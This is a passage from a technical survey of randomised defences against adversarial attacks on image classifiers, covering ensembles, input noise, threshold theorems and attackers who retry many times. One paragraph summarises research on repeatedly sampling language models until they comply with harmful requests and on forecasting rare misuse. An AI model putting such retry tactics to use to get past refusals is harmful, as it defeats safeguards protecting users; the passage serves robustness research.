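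Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the networks in the ensemble one at a time, starting with the one that has the most weight. It treats each network as linear around the current point, estimates the direction and distance of the nearest decision boundary, and adjusts the perturbation to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's exact average accuracy does not rise. After going through all the networks, it starts again from the new point. For two-class linear classifiers that all label the original input correctly, they prove that ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists, and that PGD on the average loss may not. Their evidence for neural networks is only experimental.

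| Images and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture of two, PGD on the average loss | Mixture of two, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. The first and last columns come from different attacks, so they are not strictly comparable. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights and attacked with ARC, accuracy was always highest with all the weight on the first network.

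Meunier and colleagues had also trained mixtures on CIFAR-10 and reported a gain of slightly more than one percentage point over adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They used a stronger form of PGD, adapted to mixtures. If that attack also followed the average loss, their small gain may be an overestimate too.

ARC works through a short list of networks, so it cannot be used on a defence that adds continuous noise. Attacks used to test those defences still follow the average loss, as in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The two-network example gives a reason to doubt such tests even when the average is exact.

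### When a mixture does help

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what such ensembles can achieve. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two classifiers. Let p be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation. If p is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂, the best mixture uses each classifier half the time, and its risk is

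(η₁ + η₂ − p) / 2

Otherwise the developer should use the better classifier alone. For example, if two classifiers each have a risk of 0.50 and p = 0.10, the mixture's risk is 0.45. Uneven odds such as 80 to 20 are never the only best choice.

This way of counting also shows that the original accuracy of 0.55 was impossible. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the adversarial risk of the second network at 1, since nothing in its training protected it against attacks on itself. The attacker could fool the first network on at least 58% of the inputs, and succeeds at least 80% of the time by attacking that network on those inputs. On the remaining 42%, the attacker targets the second network and succeeds at least 20% of the time. The risk is therefore at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548, so the accuracy is at most about 0.45.

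For a larger ensemble, with the risks sorted from lowest to highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that

min over k of (ηₖ / k) ≤ risk of the mixture ≤ risk of the worst member

The upper bound favours randomness, because a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores has no such guarantee and can be less robust than every one of its members. The lower bound describes the ideal case, in which no perturbation fools more than one network. Four networks with a risk of 0.5 each could then reach 0.125. The risk for real networks is far above this bound, because a perturbation that fools one usually fools others too.

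They used these results to design a training method, BARRE, which trains the first network adversarially. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before and trains on adversarial examples against the whole mixture, including itself, so that no member is left undefended. The method also recalculates the best odds during training. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ARC was 52.1%, compared with 48.7% for a single network, and accuracy on clean images rose from 81.0% to 83.5%. Choosing at random among four networks that were adversarially trained separately gave 51.4% under ARC, so most of the gain in robustness does not require BARRE.

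Randomness therefore protects the model here, by about three points, against an attacker with one try per input. A fixed-seed version that kept the first network would lose those points. But a deterministic ensemble that combined the scores of four networks reached 52.2%, which is practically the same result. It ran all four networks for every image, using 4.4 billion operations, while the randomised ensemble ran one, using 1.1 billion. The saving in computation is the stronger argument for BARRE, at least for a developer who can store four networks but can't run them all for every image.

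Random noise on the input is also a mixture, with infinitely many members, and here the case for randomness does not depend on which attack the tester chose. In their 2021 paper on randomised classifiers, Pinot and colleagues prove that if a classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise its error by at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.5, this is 38 percentage points with σ = 0.5 and 20 points with σ = 1. More noise gives a tighter bound but usually lowers the accuracy from which the attacker starts. On CIFAR-10, they report over 82% accuracy on clean images and a guaranteed 45% against an attacker with a budget of 0.5.

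### Attackers who see only the outputs

All these results assume a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker who can read the model's scores estimates the gradient by sending an image, sending it again with a small change, and comparing the scores. A defence that adds fresh noise to every query disturbs this comparison.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a defence that adds random noise to each query. They find that its strength depends on the ratio of this noise to the size of the attacker's test changes. Suppose the model's score rises by one for each unit of change in one direction. The attacker tests a change of 0.01 in that direction, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each query. The true difference between the two scores is 0.01, but the noise in that difference has a standard deviation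 of about 0.028. The attacker has to average about eight pairs of queries to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

Repetition takes a white-box attacker only computing time, but in the black-box case each repetition is a query, which the service can charge for, limit or flag as suspicious. Larger test changes would improve the ratio of test change to noise, but they estimate the gradient less accurately wherever the score curves. Qin and colleagues find that this ratio also matters against attackers who adapt to the noise. They propose fine-tuning the network on noisy images so that the defence can add more noise without lowering accuracy on clean images.

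*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) proposes a similar defence with small noise, but attributes strong protection against adaptive white-box attackers to adversarial training rather than random noise. Later work, such as *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), studies randomness in the network's features. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also aims to weaken query-based attacks.

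This argument for randomness is sound as long as the attacker lacks a copy of the model and queries are scarce. An attacker who can train a good imitation of the model can compute gradients on the imitation and needs few queries. Randomness can also leak information, which is why *Dashed Line Defense*, though designed against score-based attackers, is deterministic by default.

### Attackers who must choose in advance

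Computer scientists have long used random choices to protect algorithms from an "oblivious adversary", who knows the algorithm and the distribution of its random draws but must choose the input before the draw. This adversary is the white-box attacker used in standard tests, limited to one attempt. In *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to use random choices as a defence against it.

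In one simple task, a network reads a list of items, can store only some of them, and must then recall one. If it always stores the first five of twenty, an adversary can always make it fail by asking for the sixth. If it stores five at random, it has a 25% chance of answering any question correctly.

von Oswald and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose several deterministic models tie for the best worst-case loss, and no single input is the worst one for all of them. Then a random choice among them has a strictly lower worst-case expected loss than any deterministic model. A model that can already answer every input correctly has nothing to gain. The condition is the one from matching pennies again, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's p measures how often it holds for two image classifiers.

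Yao's minimax principle limits the case for randomised defences. For any fixed distribution of inputs, some single value of the random seed does at least as well on average as the randomised algorithm. A set of adversarial images prepared in advance is such a distribution, so some fixed-seed version of the defence will do at least as well on it as the randomised version. A tester can therefore see the benefit of randomness only if the attacker responds to the defence under test.

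The experiments support this on small problems. Networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on average loss learned to ignore the random seed. When training gave much more weight to the hardest inputs, the networks began to use the seed, both in the recall task and in colouring a ring of ten points so that neighbours differ. The "adversarial" inputs in these experiments were hard ones, at the 95th percentile of difficulty, not perturbed images.

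Running the network with many seeds and taking a majority vote produced the most striking improvement, bringing recall close to perfect even on hard inputs. In the recall task, each run stores a different selection of items, so the vote draws on far more memory than any one run has. With enough seeds, such a vote is also nearly deterministic.

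## When a deterministic classifier can match a randomised one

Whether a random choice lowers adversarial risk depends on which deterministic classifiers the developer could use instead. In the earlier example with points on a line, a coin toss between two bad classifiers beat both of them, but a classifier that always gave the same label beat the coin toss. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given randomised one, although it may be more complicated than any classifier in the mixture. With three or more classes, there may be no such classifier. These results assume an attacker who has one attempt per input and knows everything except the random draw.

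### The matching penny gap

Take a mixture of classifiers, each with a probability, or weight, of being the one that answers. For an input x with true label y, define two quantities:

- V(x, y) is the total weight of the classifiers that the attacker can fool when free to choose a separate perturbation for each.
- S(x, y) is the largest weight that the attacker can fool with a single perturbation.

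The matching penny gap at that input is

π(x, y) = V(x, y) − S(x, y)

For two classifiers with equal weights, the gap is 1/2 if the attacker can fool either one but never both at once, and zero otherwise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − E[π(x, y)]

where the average uses the mixture's weights and E runs over the data.

The proof starts with a single deterministic classifier, whose worst-case error at an input is one if some perturbation fools it and zero otherwise. Averaging these errors using the mixture's weights gives V(x, y), so the average risk of the members is E[V]. Against the mixture, the attacker must choose one perturbation, and the probability of an error is the total weight of the classifiers it fools. The best perturbation achieves S(x, y), so the mixture's risk is E[S]. The difference between the two risks, E[V]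 − E[S], is the expected gap.

A mixture therefore beats the best classifier available exactly when its expected gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the best risk. Suppose the best classifier has a risk of 0.50 and the developer mixes it evenly with one whose risk is 0.54. The average is 0.52, so the mixture helps only if the expected gap exceeds 0.02. With two classifiers and even odds, the expected gap is half the share p that Dbouk and Shanbhag use, and the identity reduces to their formula.

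Some randomised mixtures are no more robust than the best single classifier in them. One example is a mixture of classifiers that answer "1" within a distance r of a fixed region and "0" elsewhere, where only r differs between them. An attacker who moves a "0" input into the "1" region of one classifier also moves it into the "1" region of every classifier with a larger r. One perturbation therefore fools every classifier that the attacker could fool separately, so randomising over r gains nothing.

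Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a mixture with a gap of 1. All the data sit at one point, with label "1", and the attacker can move the point anywhere within a circle around it. Each classifier answers "0" on and beyond a straight line that touches the circle at a different place. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the point to where its line touches the circle, but that move fools no other classifier. Every member therefore has a risk of 1, while a uniform mixture of all of them has a risk of 0. But a classifier that always answers "1" also has a risk of 0. The gap measures only the mixture's improvement over its own members, so a mixture with a large gap may be little or no better than a classifier from outside it.

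### Four points and two straight lines

A less extreme example has four points in the plane and an attacker who can move each of them by a distance of 1.

- The centre point, at (0, 1), belongs to class 1 and carries half of the probability.
- The left point at (−2.7, 1.1), the right point at (2.7, 1.1) and the bottom point at (0, −2) belong to class 0 and carry one sixth each.

Suppose the developer can only use linear classifiers, which split the plane along a straight line. Leaving the centre point unprotected would make the risk at least 1/2, so a good classifier has to protect it. A line that protects the centre point cannot also protect both side points, because the centre point lies almost exactly between them. It also cannot protect the bottom point together with either side point, though it comes close. It can therefore protect at most one of the three class 0 points, and the lowest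 possible risk is 1/3.

Two mirror-image classifiers reach this value. Classifier f answers "1" where

0.825 x₁ + 0.565 x₂ + 0.537 > 0

and classifier g is the same with a minus sign before 0.825. Both protect the centre. Beyond that, f protects only the left point and g only the right one. Both are vulnerable at the bottom point, but the attacker needs to move it up and to the right to fool f, and up and to the left to fool g. No single move within the budget fools both.

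If the developer tosses a fair coin between f and g, the attacker succeeds half the time at each of the three class 0 points. The risk is 3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is lower than any linear classifier can achieve. The identity gives the same risk, because the gap is 1/2 at the bottom point and zero elsewhere. The expected gap is therefore 1/12, and 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

### The threshold theorem

For a problem with two classes, let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "1" on input x. A developer can turn it into a deterministic classifier by choosing a threshold α between 0 and 1 and answering "1" whenever h(x) is greater than α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

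R(h) ≥ ∫ R(hᵅ) dα ≥ inf R(hᵅ)

where R is the adversarial risk, hᵅ is the classifier with threshold α, and the integral and the infimum run over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The integral is just the average risk of the threshold classifiers. Since the mixture's risk is no lower than this average, some threshold does at least as well as the mixture.

For an input of class 0, the attacker's best move against the randomised classifier is to the reachable point where h is highest. If h is 0.3 at that point, the randomised classifier errs 30% of the time. The same point is the best attack on every threshold classifier, and it fools the 30% of them whose thresholds are below 0.3. For an input of class 1, the attacker looks for the lowest value of h instead, and the same reasoning applies. The error at each input, averaged over the thresholds, therefore equals the randomised classifier's error there.

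This is the identity from before with a gap of zero. Raising the threshold shrinks the region where the classifier answers "1", so the regions lie inside one another, and one perturbation fools all the threshold classifiers that the attacker can fool at that input. (The first inequality is an equality if h is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers ensembles and the usual kinds of noise.)

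In the four-point example, h can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are two different threshold classifiers. If the threshold is below 1/2, the classifier outputs 1 wherever f or g does, so its region is the union of theirs. If the threshold is 1/2 or more, it outputs 1 only where both f and g do, so its region is the intersection.

| Point | Weight | f | g | Coin toss | Union | Intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
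| Centre (class 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left (class 0) | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Right (class 0) | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom (class 0) | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial risk | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The union has an error of 1/2, which is worse than either line, but the intersection makes no errors. The intersection is a wedge that opens upwards around the centre point, and its tip is 1.05 away from the bottom point, just out of the attacker's reach. The two errors average to 1/4, as the theorem requires. A single straight line cannot bound a wedge, so the deterministic classifier that beats the coin toss is not in the linear class. The constant classifier in the earlier one-dimensional example arises in the same way, as the intersection of two regions that do not overlap.

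These two facts resolve most of the apparent conflict in the literature. Pinot, Meunier and their colleagues showed what a developer can gain by mixing. Other groups proved that a deterministic classifier can be optimal in binary problems, but they let the developer choose from practically every function that assigns labels to inputs, so the wedge was always available.

### Ensembles, noise and the choice of threshold

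If a randomised ensemble picks each of its M networks with equal probability, the threshold theorem leaves only M candidate classifiers, where the k-th outputs "1" when at least k networks do. With unequal probabilities, there can be up to 2ᴹ candidates. Each candidate is a weighted vote, like those boosting algorithms produce. If a defence adds random noise to the input, the threshold classifier computes the probability of "1" under the noise and compares it with α.

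Randomised smoothing does this too, but it normally uses a threshold of 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that in binary problems smoothing is at least as robust as noise injection, but their theorem supports this only if the developer can choose the threshold. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the attacker can always find a point where the noisy classifier errs 60% of the time. The attacker can then raise h to 0.6 for class 0 inputs and lower it to 0.4 for class 1 inputs.

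| Threshold | Class 0 under attack | Class 1 under attack | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.4 | always wrong | always right | 0.5 |
| From 0.4 to below 0.6 | always wrong | always wrong | 1.0 |
| 0.6 or more | always right | always wrong | 0.5 |

The randomised classifier has a risk of 0.6, while a vote with a threshold of 1/2 always fails. The best thresholds have a lower risk than the randomised classifier, but only because they give up on classifying one of the attacked classes correctly, which few developers would want.

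The majority vote, which returns whichever label has more than half of the randomised classifier's probability, has at most twice that classifier's adversarial risk. The vote fails only on inputs where an attacker can raise the randomised classifier's error to at least 1/2. If such inputs make up a share s of the data, they contribute at least s/2 to the randomised classifier's risk, so s is at most twice that risk. The bound holds for any number of classes.

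### When mixing never helps

The developer could not use the wedge because only straight lines were available. If a family of binary classifiers already contains every such combination, no randomised ensemble of its members can improve on it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the condition in terms of the regions where the classifiers answer "1". If the union and the intersection of any two of these regions are also the "1" regions of classifiers in the family, then randomised ensembles and single members can approach the same lowest risk.

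The reason is that every threshold classifier consists of unions and intersections. With three equally likely members whose regions are A, B and C, the rule "at least two answer 1" gives the region

(A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C) ∪ (B ∩ C)

Unequal weights give longer expressions of the same kind, because an extra vote for "1" never changes the answer from "1" to "0". A family closed under union and intersection contains all of these rules, and by the threshold theorem one of them matches the ensemble.

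The set of all measurable classifiers meets the closure condition, and so do the nested regions that differ only in their distance r, since the union of any two is the larger one and their intersection is the smaller. Linear classifiers don't meet it. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't either, because a network that computes the intersection of two others may need to be about as large as both together. For real networks, the condition mostly shows that a developer would need a larger model to do without the randomness.

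### Three classes

With three classes, a randomised classifier can outperform every deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues analyse an example by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim in which three equally likely points, labelled cat, dog and fox, form a triangle. For each pair of points, the attacker can reach some input from both, but no input is reachable from all three. This is true of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and an L2 budget of 0.55, because the midpoint of each side is 0.5 from its two corners while the centre is 0.577 from all three.

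A deterministic classifier has to give each midpoint one label. If it labels the midpoint between the cat and the dog "cat", the attacker can move the dog there so that it is misclassified. The attacker can therefore cause an error on at least one animal in every pair, so at most one of the three animals is safe, and the lowest risk a deterministic classifier can achieve is 2/3.

A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin between "cat" and "dog" at any point the attacker could have reached from either animal, and do the same for the other two pairs. The attacker then succeeds at most half the time, so the risk is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the probabilities of the two correct labels at each midpoint add up to at most 1. The guaranteed accuracies for those two animals therefore also add up to at most 1. Since this holds for all three pairs, the average accuracy is at most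 1/2.

The coin tosses are equivalent to a mixture of six deterministic classifiers, one for each way of ranking the animals. A classifier that ranks the cat above the dog and the dog above the fox answers "cat" wherever the attacker could have started from the cat, and "dog" wherever else the attacker could have started from the dog. Only the top-ranked animal is safe, so each classifier has a risk of 2/3. At any one animal, the attacker can fool four of the six classifiers using a different move for each if needed, but at most three with a single move. The gap is 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6, so by the identity the mixture has a risk of 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

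The threshold argument fails with three classes because the attacker no longer has a single number to push up or down. With two classes, the same move is the best attack on every threshold classifier, but with three, the attacker can move the cat towards the dog or the fox, and these two moves fool different classifiers.

### How large the advantage can get

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extend the triangle to any finite set of labelled points. They allow every possible classifier, so no limit on the model's size affects the comparison. For each point i, let wᵢ be its share of the data and qᵢ the lowest probability of a correct answer that the attacker can force. The best possible accuracy under attack is the maximum of

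Σ wᵢ qᵢ

where the values of qᵢ must add up to at most 1 over any group of points that have different labels and all share a reachable input. For a randomised classifier, qᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1. For a deterministic classifier, it has to be 0 or 1.

The limit of 1 holds because the probabilities of different labels on the same input cannot add up to more than 1. Conversely, any set of values within the limits corresponds to a real classifier. On each input, this classifier gives every class the largest qᵢ among the points of that class that the attacker could have started from.

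Graph theorists call these problems fractional set packing and set packing. The fractional version is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, while the version restricted to zeros and ones is hard in general. If the data were a known finite list of points, the best randomised classifier would often be easier to compute than the best deterministic one.

For the triangle, the deterministic problem allows only one qᵢ to be 1, and the randomised problem allows all three to be 1/2. This gives risks of 2/3 and 1/2, in agreement with the direct calculation. The same pattern works for K points from K classes, in which every pair shares a reachable input but no three points do. A deterministic classifier can protect one point in K, and a randomised one can still toss a coin everywhere, so the advantage of randomness is at least

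1/2 − 1/K

That is zero for two classes, 1/6 for three and 0.4 for ten.

None of these examples can occur in the L-infinity norm, the usual one for images. In this norm, the attacker's permitted region is a box, and if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes share a point. In each coordinate the boxes are intervals, and the largest lower end must lie below the smallest upper end because those two ends belong to boxes that overlap. A deterministic classifier can therefore do as well as a randomised one within such a group.

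Other patterns do give a randomised classifier an advantage in L-infinity. One example is a ring of five equally likely points, each sharing reachable inputs only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, for a risk of 3/5. Tossing a coin between the neighbours' labels on each shared input lowers the risk to 1/2, an advantage of 1/10. Only neighbours need different labels, which takes three classes, because alternating two labels around a ring of five would give some pair of neighbours the same label.

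Starting from this ring, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues build larger examples with a procedure from graph theory. Each round multiplies the number of points by six, but the number that a deterministic classifier can protect grows at most fourfold. After two rounds there are 180 points, of which a deterministic classifier can protect at most 32, or 18%. No three points share an input, so a coin toss still protects each point half the time. Its advantage is now at least 0.32 and approaches 1/2 with more rounds, in any Lp norm with p greater than 1, including L-infinity.

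Randomisation can at most halve the risk of the best deterministic classifier. This is because any randomised classifier can be made deterministic by always returning the label with more than half of the probability, which at most doubles its risk. If the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 0.9, randomisation can reduce it to no less than 0.45. A risk of 0.1 can fall to no less than 0.05.

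These examples are built for the purpose and probably do not resemble photographs. Two points conflict only if they have different labels and lie within twice the budget of each other. If no points conflict, both kinds of classifier can reach a risk of zero, so randomness has no advantage. Researchers usually choose a budget small enough that a changed photograph looks the same to a person. A conflict between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog would then require an image that people could mistake for either, which should be rare.

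Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that randomness can help only if the set of points contains at least one of two patterns. In the first, every pair of points in some group shares a reachable input, but no input is reachable from the whole group. In the second, the conflict graph contains an odd ring of at least five points or the complement of one. A program can check for these patterns in polynomial time. Finding one does not guarantee that randomness helps, because the weights of the points also matter. Deciding whether the advantage reaches a given size is computationally hard. The results cover only finite sets of points, and the general case remains open.

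### A vote over seeds drawn in advance

A threshold classifier based on noise needs the exact probability of each label, which a program can rarely compute. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a way to remove the randomness with less computation. The developer draws t random seeds once and reuses them for every input. The resulting classifier runs the randomised one with each seed and returns the majority label.

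Let A be the set of perturbed versions of an input that the attacker may choose from, and |A| its size. Choose a margin η between 0 and 1/2 and a small failure probability δ, and draw

t = (100 / η²) · log(|A| / δ)

seeds. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the vote has an adversarial risk of at most

δ + (share of inputs where the attacker can push the randomised classifier's error to 1/2 − η or more)

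If the randomised classifier has a risk of ε, that share is at most 2ε / (1 − 2η).

If the error stays below 1/2 − η on every perturbed version of an input, the probability that the seeds make the vote wrong on a given version falls exponentially as t grows. Adding these probabilities over all |A| versions bounds the chance that the vote fails on any of them, so t has to grow only with the logarithm of |A| to keep that chance small. Because the bound covers every version at once, it still holds if the attacker knows the seeds.

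The theorem applies only when the attacker has finitely many options, which is true of digital images but not of inputs with continuous values. Its guarantee also requires an enormous number of seeds. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker set each of them in up to 17 ways. The natural logarithm of 17³⁰⁷² is about 8,700, so with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives 87 million seeds. The formula's constant factor of 100 is larger than necessary, and a standard bound on sums of random draws reduces the number to about 440,000, which is still far too many network runs for classifying one image. Fewer seeds may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

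The guarantee is also weak for defences that are often wrong. With the same η and δ, a randomised classifier with a risk of 0.05 yields a vote with a risk of at most 0.135. Once the original risk reaches 0.4, the general bound is 1 or more, so it guarantees nothing. The randomised ensembles on CIFAR-10 had risks of nearly 0.5. For such a defence, the vote's risk depends on how the errors are distributed. If the attacker succeeds 90% of the time on half the images and never on the rest, the vote raises the risk only from 0.45 to 0.5. In the triangle, the error is exactly 1/2 at every point, and no deterministic classifier can match the coin toss, so the theorem can give no guarantee there.

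Ahmadi and colleagues also tried fixed randomness on CIFAR-10, using a defence with random filters in its first layer. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and took a majority vote. The vote's accuracy under PGD was 63.0%, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence. This does not test the theorem, which fixes the seeds of a single classifier after training, whereas these networks were trained with their filters already fixed. The attacks may also have been weak, since both defences scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger test.

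### What exists and what a developer can train

The threshold theorem shows that a good deterministic classifier exists, but that classifier can be hard to compute and to find. To match a randomised ensemble, it has to count votes, so in general it runs every network instead of one. To match a classifier that adds random noise to its input, it needs a probability over infinitely many draws of the noise. The developer also has to find the right threshold by measuring the adversarial risk of each candidate with an attack that may miss adversarial examples.

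Good randomised classifiers are not easy to obtain either. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk of an ensemble is a convex, piecewise linear function of the odds of picking each network, so a simple descent method can find the best odds for a fixed set of networks if the attack always finds the worst perturbation. With three networks, it is enough to try a short list of odds, such as a third each, or a half and two quarters.

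Finding suitable networks is the harder part. A second network is useless if its risk is more than twice that of the first, and networks that work well together in a deterministic ensemble may work poorly in a random one. Dbouk and Shanbhag took five small MobileNet networks trained for CIFAR-10 with MRBoost, a method for deterministic ensembles, and computed the best probabilities for choosing among them at random. These were a quarter for each of four networks and zero for the fifth.

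BARRE's random ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks matched a deterministic ensemble. BARRE also came close to MRBoost with two smaller kinds of network. The figures below are accuracies under the ARC attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Network | One network | Three, deterministic | Three, random | Four, deterministic | Four, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
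| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.4% |

The threshold theorem does not apply to this comparison, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the deterministic ensembles add up the networks' scores instead of counting votes. In practice, a deterministic classifier can still match the random ensemble if it is allowed more computation, here three or four times as much per image, which is similar to the result for two classes.

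A developer with that much computation does not need to build an ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag observe that a single larger network with adversarial training can match MRBoost's robustness using the same amount of computation.

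## What happens when the attacker can try many times

In the theory of mixtures and thresholds, the attacker gets one attempt per input, but many real systems allow more. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an upload filter can send it again after each rejection, and needs only one acceptance. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until a parent gives in. Their attacker sends the same input every time and sees only the label, so the attack needs no gradients or search. They have in mind systems where queries take little effort and carry little risk, while a single success is valuable.

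### The arithmetic of repetition

Let p be the probability that a randomised defence classifies a particular input correctly on one try. If the defence makes a new draw each time, the tries are independent, and the probability that all N answers are correct is

pᴺ

If a defence is correct on each try with probability p, the first error takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, so an attacker needs about 100 tries when p = 0.99. To keep the chance of any error below 1% over 1,000 tries, p would have to be about 0.99999.

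Accuracy on a test set is the average of p over the inputs, but this average does not determine how much repeated attempts reduce accuracy. Here are two randomised defences and a fixed-seed version, all with 90% accuracy on a single try.

| Tries | p = 0.9 on every input | p = 1 on nine inputs in ten, 0 on the rest | Fixed seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 90% |
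| 20 | 12% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 90% |

For a given average, repetition reduces accuracy most when all values of p are equal, and not at all when every value is 0 or 1. A developer who reports only the average therefore leaves out how the values are distributed, which matters most against a persistent attacker. Repetition also adds nothing once an attack pushes p to zero, as when Athalye and colleagues fooled random resizing in ten draws out of ten.

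Language models are good for measuring how such probabilities vary, because they usually sample their answers at random. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded was 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the chance of success on one attempt. Across all the requests, the share with no success after k attempts fell much more slowly for most models, as a power of k, because a few requests had very small values of s. One model had no such requests, and its share fell faster. Tests with few samples miss these small probabilities, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that they can often be extrapolated. When they used 900 queries to forecast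 the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

### An inequality that holds only on average

Lucas and colleagues claim slightly more than the arithmetic supports. They say that pᴺ ≤ q is guaranteed, where q is the accuracy of the fixed-seed version on an input. But on a single input, q can only be 0 or 1. If p is 0.9 and the fixed draw is a bad one for that input, q is 0, while the randomised defence still has an 81% chance of surviving two tries.

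The inequality does hold on average over the choice of seed. A randomly picked seed gives the right answer on this input with probability p, and if it does, it gives that answer on every try. The average accuracy over seeds is therefore p for any number of tries, and pᴺ is never larger than p.

Choosing an unlucky seed can still leave a developer worse off for the first few tries. If p is 0.9 on every input and the chosen seed gets only 85% of inputs right, the randomised defence does better on the attacker's first try but worse from the second onwards.

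### The smoothing experiment

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing with a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images. They ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, shuffled the resulting labels and divided them into groups of n. The most common label in a group counted as one prediction by the smoothed classifier. With n = 100, this gave 1,000 predictions per image, and they estimated p as the share that were correct. Averaging pᴺ over the images gives the accuracy after N tries. The fixed-seed version reused the same n noise draws, so it needed only one prediction per image.

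The fixed-seed version's accuracy stays constant as N increases, while the randomised version's accuracy starts close to it and then falls below it. This happened at every group size tested, including the 100 copies used in the original method.

Nobody had perturbed these test images, so the noise itself caused the extra errors. Voting reduces these errors, except on images where the network's labels for the noisy copies are almost evenly split. Suppose there are two labels and the defence votes over 101 copies. If the network is right on 60% of the copies, the vote is wrong about 2% of the time, and 20 tries produce at least one error about a third of the time. If the network is right on 70% of the copies, the vote is wrong less than once in 50,000 tries.

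The experiment always returned the most common label, so it counted many errors that the original smoothing method would have avoided by declining to answer when the vote was close. But an error that occurs once in 10,000 predictions will usually not appear in a sample of 1,000, so the estimate of p would be exactly 1 for many such images. The measured curve for n = 100 may therefore fall too slowly when N is large.

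### Changing the image between tries

The line stays flat only if the attacker sends exactly the same image every time. An attacker who keeps getting the same answer will change the image, and the answer can then change even with a fixed seed.

How much fixing the noise helps depends on how far the attacker can change the input and how large the noise is. Suppose the input is a single number, 0, and the network makes an error on anything above 1. The defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker can change the input by up to 0.1. The best attack is to submit 0.1, which the network gets wrong if the noise is above 0.9. That happens in 3.6% of draws, so if the noise is redrawn for each try, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the noise is drawn once and reused, the attacker succeeds for only 3.6% of seeds, however many tries they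 make. The network would get the unchanged input wrong for 2.3% of seeds.

A fixed seed does well in this example because there is only one direction to move in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even a small budget permits an enormous number of images, and the attacker can search for one that fails under the fixed draw. The fixed-seed version's accuracy would then also fall with more tries. The smoothing experiment doesn't include such a search. It shows that fresh noise does worse than a fixed seed when the attacker resubmits the same image, but it doesn't measure how much better a fixed seed would do against an attacker who adapts.

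### One success, reused everywhere

A successful attack is also more useful to the attacker when the seed is fixed, because the same image will work every time. If the developer ships the same seed with every copy of the software, the image will work on every copy.

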